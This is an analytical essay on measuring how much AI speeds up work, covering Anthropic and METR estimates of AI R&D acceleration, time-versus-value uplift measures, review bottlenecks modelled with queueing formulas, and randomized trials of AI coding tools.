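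Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much uplift it would take to double the pace. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift in its survey, while Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt also suspected that the survey answers did not correspond to any well-defined kind of uplift, in which case an uplift ten times as large would not be well defined either. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace as a threshold for serious risk.

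### Measuring the models instead of the code

During the rest of 2026, Anthropic and METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress. They used a capability index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared its recent rate of increase with the earlier rate. The index tracks model capability, which the code is meant to improve, so it is much closer to an outcome than a line count is. But it cannot show why progress sped up. By April, Anthropic's version of the index had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the trend. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains and concluded that they had worked without much help from AI.

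By August the company had changed its position. In its public risk report, it said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

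METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

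Two accounts of the eightfold rise give different baselines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked in the opposite direction from Kwa, starting with overall progress and calculating the labor uplift it would require. If AI doubles overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, since growth in training compute contributes part of the total. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor uplift must be the square of that, four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for October was about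 ten times. Anthropic staff were informally reporting about twelve.

The line count had suggested two to three in the spring. Stronger models arrived in between, and Kwa's estimate leaves out help with work other than code, so both estimates could be roughly right for their dates. The benchmarks may also overstate progress on messier work, or Cotra's chain of assumptions may magnify a modest error at the start. The chain includes a squaring step, so an input of 1.5 instead of 2.5 would lower the labor uplift from 6.3 to 2.3.

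*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to write code or act as an assistant. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. One evident gap is that loss doesn't reflect the later training, which now supplies many of the skills that customers pay for. The post tracks progress with loss and the capability index, neither of which depends on how many lines of code were merged.

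Anthropic could make its line count far more informative with data it has or could easily collect. Time records or a short staff diary would show what share of the week people now spend on coding. Comparing that share with an estimate for 2024 would replace the guess of 0.5 and help indicate σ, since an unchanged share points to a value near 1. Engineers could judge how many lines each feature needed in a sample of merged features from 2024 and 2026, without being told which year each came from. Splitting the total by importance would test the assumption about high-stakes code, and reporting the median contributor's line count beside the mean would show whether a handful of people account for the rise. Published figures for experiment compute would help with the last step, from researchers' work to research progress.

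## Checking whether the extra work was worth doing

Even when corrected for length, a line count includes every additional line, whether or not it was worth writing. Kwa (2026) partly allowed for this by giving routine code less weight in the model of Anthropic's eightfold rise, but the problem affects any count. AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, and people respond by doing more of the tasks it speeds up most. A time log can then show huge savings on many tasks even though the week's work as a whole is worth only a little more than before.

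### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR set out three measures of uplift, two based on time and one on value. Uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks are each the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. The new tasks include any that people still do by hand. Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, when people can choose their tasks in both cases.

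Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write t⁰ and t¹ for the time each task takes before and after AI, x⁰ and x¹ for how many of each task a person chooses to do, and u for the value of the result. Summing over all tasks:

- Uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰
- Uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)
- Uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same difficulty. Their estimate of how much prices rose depends on whether they use last year's shopping basket or this year's.

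In METR's example, a software engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. Before AI, the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time per pull request but doesn't change the time per document. The engineer still spends half the day on each, so completes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks used to take eight hours and now take six, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value depends on how well additional pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. METR uses the formula value = √(documents × pull requests), which gives a higher result for a balanced mix. The day's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%, whereas counting only pull requests would show a gain of 100%.

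The three measures move apart as the speedup grows. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and a document still takes one hour either way:

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 of a pull request |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
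| Old tasks | 8 hours → 6 hours (+33%) | 8 hours → 4.8 hours (+67%) |
| Value | 4 → 5.7 (+41%) | 1.8 → 4 (+124%) |
| New tasks | 12 hours → 8 hours (+50%) | 24 hours → 8 hours (+200%) |

### Why the measures fall in this order

The order follows from the engineer's choices. In the fivefold case, the engineer could finish the old day's work in 4.8 hours with AI, and so could do 1.67 times as much of it in eight. The engineer chose a different mix, so the new day must be worth at least 1.67 times the old one. Before AI, the new day's work would have taken 24 hours, so the engineer could have done a third of it in eight. The engineer chose the old day's work instead, so the old day must have been worth at least a third of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most three times the old.

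This reasoning holds only if people know how much AI speeds up each task and spend their time accordingly. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and leaves pull requests alone, but the engineer believes the reverse and spends six hours on pull requests. The engineer finishes four documents and six pull requests that day. Uplift is 33% on old tasks and 25% on new tasks, but the gain in value is 22%, below both of the figures that were supposed to bound it. Such mistakes are likely, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster. METR adds that people may spend time on a tool now to be good at it later, and that employees do not always pursue what their employer values.

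The argument also holds only if value grows in proportion to the work, so that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The claims office doesn't meet this condition if it reviews each claim four times as fast but has no more claims of the same importance to review. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, an issue of a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about value. METR's economists conceded that they had simplified but said that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

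Cunningham and Whitfill give a version that doesn't require proportionality. They measure value in hours of free time and compare amounts instead of ratios. The gain in value is then at least the hours AI saves on the old tasks and at most the hours it saves on the new ones. This still requires people to choose well.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) explains the name with an analogy. AI speeds up some tasks more than others, as if the price of a Cadillac fell to that of a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches is better off, but by less than the old price difference, which the driver had been unwilling to pay.

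Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. An eight-hour day would then contain almost sixteen hours of work, and the uplift on new tasks would be nearly twofold. Cunningham guesses that the real gain from AI is much smaller, because AI mostly speeds up tasks like fact-checking and making charts that Cunningham would otherwise not spend time on.

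Whitfill had a similar experience with personal apps, and began building them with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not by enough to make the apps worth building. Suppose an app takes 200 hours by hand, 20 hours with an earlier tool and one hour now. Someone who chose not to build it when it took 20 hours values it at less than 20 hours of their time. Building it now therefore gains them less than 19 hours, even though comparing the time logged with the time by hand would show 199 hours saved.

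The same reasoning puts limits on the claims office's fourfold figure. Suppose the office used to review 1,000 large claims a month at an hour each and paid 3,000 small ones unchecked, because checking one was not worth an hour. With AI a review takes 15 minutes, and the office reviews all 4,000. Reviewing a small claim must be worth between 15 minutes and an hour of staff time, so the 3,000 extra reviews are worth between 750 and 3,000 hours. If reviewing a large claim was worth exactly the hour it used to take, the value uplift is between 1.75 and 4. If it was worth three hours, which is plausible because the office always chose to check large claims, the uplift is between 1.25 and 2.

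### Estimates built on the tasks people bring to AI

Many published estimates start from records of AI use, which consist of new tasks. An ambitious example is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken about an hour and a half on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the tasks by wages. They calculated that if the whole economy adopted current models within ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an additional 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate.

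METR restates this as a total gain of roughly 17%, which it gets by multiplying the share of paid work that Claude helps with, about 11%, by the natural logarithm of the fivefold speedup. This shortcut, which economists call Hulten's theorem, is reliable for small improvements, but for a fivefold one it holds only if people keep spending the same share of their time on each task. Cunningham calculates that a fivefold speedup on tasks that used to take 10% of someone's time raises output by 9% if the work needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, by 17.5% if time shares stay constant, and by 40% if people can easily do more of the faster tasks in place of others.

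METR sees two opposing biases in the estimate. Tamkin and McCrory took their weights from jobs as they were before AI, so their result leaves out the benefit of moving time toward tasks that AI sped up, which would make 17% too low. But the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people sent to Claude, and METR doubts that it applies to everything in the same category. One O*NET task covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. An office worker might use Claude for memos that nobody would otherwise have written and still spend as long on the category as before. METR points out that if people switch enough within categories, even an enormous speedup on the observed requests could produce almost no gain in value. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. METR thinks that 17% is probably too high overall.

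Windfall Trust disagreed, arguing that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish and that O*NET's tasks are already narrow. But a chatbot that can write a whole memo may still write one unlike those people wrote before, and a category that includes both invoices and financial statements is not very narrow.

The better reason to suspect that 80% is an overestimate is that the randomized trials Anthropic lists found smaller savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found a negative saving. Those trials used older models, but they also counted time that doesn't appear in a chat log, such as time spent checking and correcting the answer. If the saving is 40% instead of 80%, METR's version of the formula gives a total gain of about 6%.

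METR tried a similar method on its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts of work that seven technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts, and METR measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed something. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the measured time, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on uplift, partly because the model's estimates were usually longer than human estimates in the 34 cases it compared.

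Cadillac tasks account for some of the gap. METR checked eight pull requests from one staff member and found that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken unaided. If the same share applied to someone with a fourfold time saving, the work they would have done anyway would account for a factor of only 2.1, and the value uplift on their AI-assisted work would be between 2.1 and 4. The uplift over a whole day is lower still if some hours don't involve AI. Someone who gets a fourfold gain in four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings has a 2.5-fold gain overall.

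The largest time saving in the transcripts was 196-fold. With two messages that took about four minutes, a user had an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the model estimated would take 13 hours by hand. Without AI, the user would probably have looked at only a few of them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, adapted the method to public code. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which these people contributed contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.

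The earlier figure represents two of only 101 contributor-days. The rise from 1% in late 2025 to 8% is more convincing because it rests on far more data. The level is less certain than the trend, because for a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also had to guess how to spread the work across days, and someone who worked for a week before recording any changes could appear to have done it all at once. Epoch presents the result as an upper limit on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

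### Asking people about value

Time estimates don't measure the value of work, so METR asked people about it directly. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. One question was about speed and three were about value, defined as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

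The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had predicted that the speed gain would be larger than the value gain, but it had expected a wider gap. It was thinking of cases such as an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The academic's speed uplift for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, whatever the website is worth.

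The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, many other respondents came from its staff's networks, and METR paid about 70% of participants. METR worded two of the value questions so that they should have produced nearly the same answer, but they did not. Respondents who misjudge how long a task takes probably find it even harder to imagine a month's work without AI.

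METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that did not fit METR's impression of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

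The survey's own designers reviewed only seven answers, so their review cannot establish how far off the other respondents were. METR thinks the medians are plausible but suspects that people would have given lower figures if they had thought longer. As a cross-check, it asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR gives this little weight because the answers varied wildly and employers receive most of the value of the work.

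### When cheap work is valuable

A task that people never did before AI may still be well worth doing. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it may be a Cadillac task.

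The fixes may have been worth making even though nobody at Anthropic had spent four years on these errors. That suggests the company had more valuable uses for four years of an engineer's time, but the fixes could have been worth three years, and Claude needed a month or less. Past neglect is also weaker evidence of low value for a company than for a person with a hobby. Whitfill knew about the apps and decided against building them, whereas valuable work in a large organization may go undone because no team is responsible for it or because, as Anthropic says of these errors, people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads.

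The example is also better than most because it includes a result, a thousandfold drop in errors. A count of 800 fixes alone could describe 800 trivial edits. But Anthropic does not say how common the errors were to begin with. Many customers would have noticed the improvement if the errors had affected one request in a thousand, but almost nobody would have if they had affected one in a hundred million.

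### Testing what the extra work is worth

Cunningham suggests two tests that an organization could run without waiting for outcomes. Staff could list their tasks and mark which ones they would do with AI and which they would do without it. The organization could also add a small artificial burden to each task, such as five minutes of solving CAPTCHAs. If staff then drop a task, it was worth at most five minutes more than the time it already took.

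Randomized trials alone do not solve the problem. Some developers told METR that they attempt different kinds of tasks when they have AI agents, so a difference in time within a trial may not reflect a difference in value. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) prevents this switching by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. The pilot compared two AI models, with no group working without AI. Its design also excludes any benefit people get from choosing better tasks, so it is better suited to measuring speed than value.

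In the claims office, an evaluator could pick 50 of the 3,000 additional claims at random and ask an experienced reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's recommendations how long a check each claim would have deserved before the system arrived. If the typical answer is five minutes, these reviews are typically not worth even the 15 minutes they now take.

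## Following the extra items through review and delivery

An extra item that was worth producing still has to get through the later stages, such as the payments department in the claims office. The stage whose capacity limits the whole process is the bottleneck. Once AI has sped up the earlier stages enough, speeding them up further only adds to the unfinished work waiting at the bottleneck.

### How much a faster first stage can add

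Suppose writing code is 30% of the work on a typical software change, and planning, review, testing and release are the other 70%. If AI doubles the speed of writing, that 30% shrinks to 15%, and a change takes 85% of the effort it used to. The team can complete 1/0.85, or 1.18, times as many changes, a gain of 18%. If writing took no time at all, the other 70% would remain and the gain would be 1/0.7, or 43%. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

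Gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

A share of 30% is realistic. The consulting firm Bain estimated that writing and testing code is 25–35% of the work of producing software, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. That article puts the overall gain from doubling the speed of that work at 15–25%, which is a little high, since the formula gives 14–21%.

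The ceiling holds only if each change needs as much of the other work as before. Kwa's model of Anthropic's code allows a larger gain at the same 30% share because researchers in the model benefit from having more code for each hour of other work. The ceiling also rises if AI speeds up testing or review.

But the gain can also be smaller than 18%, or negative. If review used to be 20% of the effort and AI-written changes take twice as long to review, each change now takes 15% (writing) + 70% (everything else, including the original review time) + 20% (extra review) = 105% of the old effort. The team is then slower overall, even though it writes changes twice as fast.

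### When reviewers fall behind

Changes also spend time waiting. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and receive 8, which arrive at random moments. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary at random, the average time a change spends in review, including the wait, is

Time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

or half a day. If developers start submitting 9.5 changes a day, it becomes two days. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled, because reviewers have lost most of the slack that let them catch up after a busy morning. The number of changes in review at any moment, which is arrivals multiplied by time, goes from 4 to 19.

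At 12 changes a day, the review backlog grows by two a day and deliveries stay at 10. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one waits four days for review. Compared with when they submitted 8 changes a day, developers are submitting 50% more, but customers are getting only 25% more. A manager can spot this by counting the items that enter and leave each stage.

Few teams let a review backlog grow forever. Developers may submit fewer changes, or reviewers may work late or start approving changes after only a glance. Hasty approvals keep the number of merged changes rising, so throughput will look best when reviewers have stopped reading closely. Officers who approve military targets under time pressure can also cut their review short, with far worse consequences.

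### Errors that come back

When reviewers miss errors, some of the work comes back for repair. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that can do its tasks by hand or let AI draft them. Drafting with AI takes almost no human time, but a reviewer spends r hours checking each draft. With probability p, an error gets past the reviewer and later takes the same team an average of R hours to repair. Longer reviews catch more errors, though each extra minute helps less than the one before and some errors may always get through. The average human time per AI-drafted task is r + p × R.

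In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and each repair takes about 2.3 hours. The average is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.85 hours per task, so a manager who tracks average time will see a saving of about 15%.

The average time a task waits before anyone starts on it depends on more than that average:

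W = λ × E[T²] / (2C × (C − λ × E[T]))

Here λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, C is the hours of attention the team can supply per hour, T is the human time a task takes, and E[ ] means the average. Because the time is squared, a four-hour job adds sixteen times as much to the average as a one-hour job. It takes four times as long, and four times as many tasks arrive and get stuck behind it. In the example, E[T²] is 1.1 by hand and about 1.63 with AI, because of the occasional long repair. With C = 1, the formula gives these times in minutes:

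| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI lengthens the wait even though it shortens the average task. Above that, the team working by hand is so close to its limit that a 15% saving matters more than the long repairs.

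Bartolucci and Vivo compare only waiting times. When working time is added, AI is never more than about a minute slower in this example. The slowdown grows when errors are rarer but take longer to fix. If only 5% of drafts caused trouble and each repair took seven hours, the average task would still take 0.85 hours of work. But with 0.6 tasks arriving per hour, the average total time, including the wait, would be 163 minutes with AI and 110 by hand.

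If the team can keep up either way, AI shortens the wait only if it raises the team's spare capacity by a larger factor than it raises E[T²]. At 0.6 tasks an hour, spare capacity grows by a factor of 1.2 and E[T²] by 1.5, so waits get longer. At 0.9, spare capacity more than doubles, so waits get shorter.

A team that cannot keep up by hand needs AI to reduce the total human time per task, including repairs, and needs to use it on enough tasks. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive every hour, the team in the example must use AI on at least 61% of them to keep the backlog from growing. Producing drafts in seconds doesn't help if checking and repairing each one takes longer than an hour.

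Bartolucci and Vivo also show that it can be rational for busy reviewers to check less, since each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. In one of their simulations, as risky drafts become more common, reviewers go from waving through drafts with up to an 11% chance of an error to waving through those with up to a 33% chance.

The model contains no field data, and its parameters are illustrative. The same mathematics would apply to outsourced work or a badly designed checklist. The model's most useful practical point is that if customers or another department have to deal with the errors, the team's own time logs will show a saving that the organization as a whole may not have made.

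### What happened in software companies

Much of the field data comes from vendors. Faros sells analysis of how AI affects engineering teams and was an early design partner for GitHub Copilot. It therefore gains both when companies adopt AI tools and when their managers worry that they cannot see the results.

Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* summarizes its July 2025 analysis of records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%, but their companies' delivery measures stayed flat. Those measures include how often a company releases software and how often a release fails, so they could stay flat even if each release contained more.

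The figures also don't fit a review stage with a fixed capacity. In the queue above, a 12% rise in arrivals makes reviews take 91% longer. Teams that merged almost twice as many pull requests must have had a lot of spare review capacity, added reviewers or spent less time on each change.

Faros' next report, *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), covers two years of data from 22,000 developers. Compared with low AI adoption, high adoption came with three times as many incidents per pull request and 28% more bugs. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the time tasks spent waiting rose by 81.8%. Merged pull requests rose by only 16.2%, and Faros now describes delivery as improving, but with drawbacks.

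This looks much more like a queue near its limit, where a 20% rise in arrivals can make reviews take more than five times as long, though the size of the increase depends on the starting load. The data are also observational, so other changes that came with high adoption, such as a rush to ship new products, could have caused some of the delay.

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google Cloud's DORA research program, draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Its measure of "throughput" is broader than a count of items and includes how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users. "Instability" covers the share of changes that degrade the service and need fixing, and the share of releases that were unplanned bug fixes.

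Google's DORA survey found in 2024 that AI use was associated with lower throughput. A year later the association was positive, but RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that AI use was still associated with more instability. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, the survey's lead described the improvement in delivery as not huge. The instability finding is easier to trust because it runs against the interest of Google, which sells AI coding tools. Both the throughput and instability findings are correlations between survey answers.

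A sample calculation in DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption, which InfoQ (2026) reports as a downtime cost of $344,000. An individual answer to DORA's survey could not reveal this rise, because respondents choose from ranges and both rates fall in the 4% to 8% range. A small rise in the rate can mean a large rise in failures if a team also makes more changes. With 50% more changes, failures over the same length of time increase by 80%, from 5 in 100 changes to 9 in 150.

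The 2025 DORA survey is the latest in the series, and DORA will not run one in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). Circei regrets the loss of a neutral benchmark but discloses running a company that competes to replace it. The 2025 survey is also dated. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), a technology journalist points out that 61% of the developers surveyed had never used an AI agent.

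*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an academic study of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software firm, which shared its data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the firm had roughly met that goal, and total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load per reviewer doubled.

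The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Based on a rough estimate from these shares and the total volume, about 1.7 times as many pull requests got a human comment as before, but about nine times as many went through with no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

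AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The firm measured success by merged pull requests, a count that does not reflect any of this. Reviewers there behaved roughly as Bartolucci and Vivo predict for a congested queue, though He and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewers skipped the right changes.

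### Finding security flaws and fixing them

The same problem arises when AI looks for security flaws. Someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and release a fix. Users then have to install it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could secure their software. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the flaws that AI has found.

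The security firm VulnCheck reviewed that list in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

The number of flaws found is therefore a poor guide to how much safer anyone is. The other 96% of the work was not necessarily wasted, since some reports may have been recent and the list may lag behind the fixes. Many flaws never matter in practice. Attackers exploit around 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If the reported flaws were typical, fewer than 70 of the 4,866 would ever be used in an attack. Knowing which ones would help maintainers a lot, so sorting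 the reports could now be worth more than finding another thousand.

Some organizations fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any full year before, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft has a large paid staff for this, while volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time. AI can find about as many flaws in their software as in Microsoft's, but the volunteers fix fewer of them.

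### Widening the bottleneck

The main reply to these concerns is that bottlenecks move, and Microsoft's October is an example. Google Cloud advises companies to expect testing and approvals to become bottlenecks and to scale them up. A company that looks slow six months after adopting AI may still be doing this. Companies can do it in several ways, and the evidence for them varies.

One way to handle the extra code is to let AI review it. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. The number of reversals per developer rose by about 40%, but pull requests grew faster. This is moderately good news, since a collapse in quality would probably have raised the share of reversals. But reversals don't capture defects that nobody noticed or code that has become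 harder to maintain.

Hiring or assigning more reviewers works in the queueing model. If the team that received 12 changes a day raised its capacity from 10 to 15, a change would spend an average of a third of a day in review instead of joining a growing backlog. At the firm in He and colleagues' study, the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold and the number of pull requests that got a human comment rose by a similar factor, but the amount of code rose much more. Careful reviewers also need to know the code, so a company cannot add them as quickly as it can buy AI subscriptions.

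Smaller changes should help too. Suppose the team with 8 changes a day splits each one in half, so that 16 arrive and reviewers can handle 20. The formula gives a quarter of a day for each half, instead of half a day for the whole, though the total work is the same. The benefit is smaller if one half is useless without the other, or if reviewers need time to understand the context of each change. DORA's survey supports the idea, finding less friction and better product performance in teams that work in small batches, as summarized in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026).

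That is also a correlation, and pull requests have grown with AI use rather than shrunk. The median pull request at the firm in He and colleagues' study grew from 35 lines to 61, and Faros found in 2025 that pull requests were 154% larger with heavy AI use.

A company can also limit the damage from errors instead of making them less frequent. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to undo a bad release. Undoing a release quickly reduces R, the work an escaped error creates, and the long repairs that delay other work. This is Spotify's own account, so it is better evidence of what the company found necessary than of how well the changes worked.

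Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, could not keep up, so Anthropic replaced it, according to Coelho's interview. The new system, Scion, removed that bottleneck within months, but few companies could build their own replacement for Git.

Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* argues that once verification, review and release keep pace with AI coding, the limit becomes deciding what to build. Develocity sells software for the verification stage, so it benefits if companies believe they should fix that stage first, but the reasoning is sound. A company at that point could deliver almost any change it wanted. Its release count would mostly reflect how many ideas it had, and it would have to look at its customers and accounts to find out whether those ideas were good.

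## Finding a fair comparison: the trials of AI and developer speed

When a company releases more software after adopting AI, it still has to work out how much of the increase AI caused. The easiest methods are to compare output before and after adoption or to compare heavy AI users with light users, but both can give estimates that are far off.

### Why the easy comparisons fail

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month before it gets an AI tool and 150 six months later, and its manager reports a 50% gain. During those six months the company also replaced a slow testing system, and a sister team with no AI tool went from 100 to 130 changes a month. If the team with AI would have improved as much as its sister without the tool, it would have reached 130, so the tool increased its throughput by about 15% (150/130 ≈ 1.15).

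Economists call this correction difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the company gave AI to the team with the easier year ahead, even the corrected estimate of 15% is too high.

Suppose a company gives the tool to 20 developers and lets them use it as they like. The ten who use it most each merge 30 changes a month and the ten who use it least each merge 20, so heavy use appears to bring a 50% gain. But before the tool arrived, the heavy users were already merging 27 and the light users 20. The heavy users' output has risen by 11%, and some of that may have another cause, since people often start using a new tool when they begin a busy project.

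Sorting by task can mislead in the opposite direction. If someone uses AI only when stuck, their AI-assisted tasks will take longer than the rest, even if the tool saves an hour on each one.

Random assignment deals with all of these, because it doesn't depend on how busy, keen or stuck anyone is. But researchers still have to choose whether to randomize people or tasks, and what to measure. Those choices explain much of the disagreement between the trials of AI in software.

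### Counting pull requests at three companies

The largest trials are dated, because they tested an early version of GitHub Copilot that only suggested completions for the code a developer was typing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access before the others. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

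*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) quotes company-level results from a paper by Cui and colleagues, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Both ranges are below the combined 26%, though inside its interval. Even with thousands of developers, these trials estimated the size of the gain only imprecisely.

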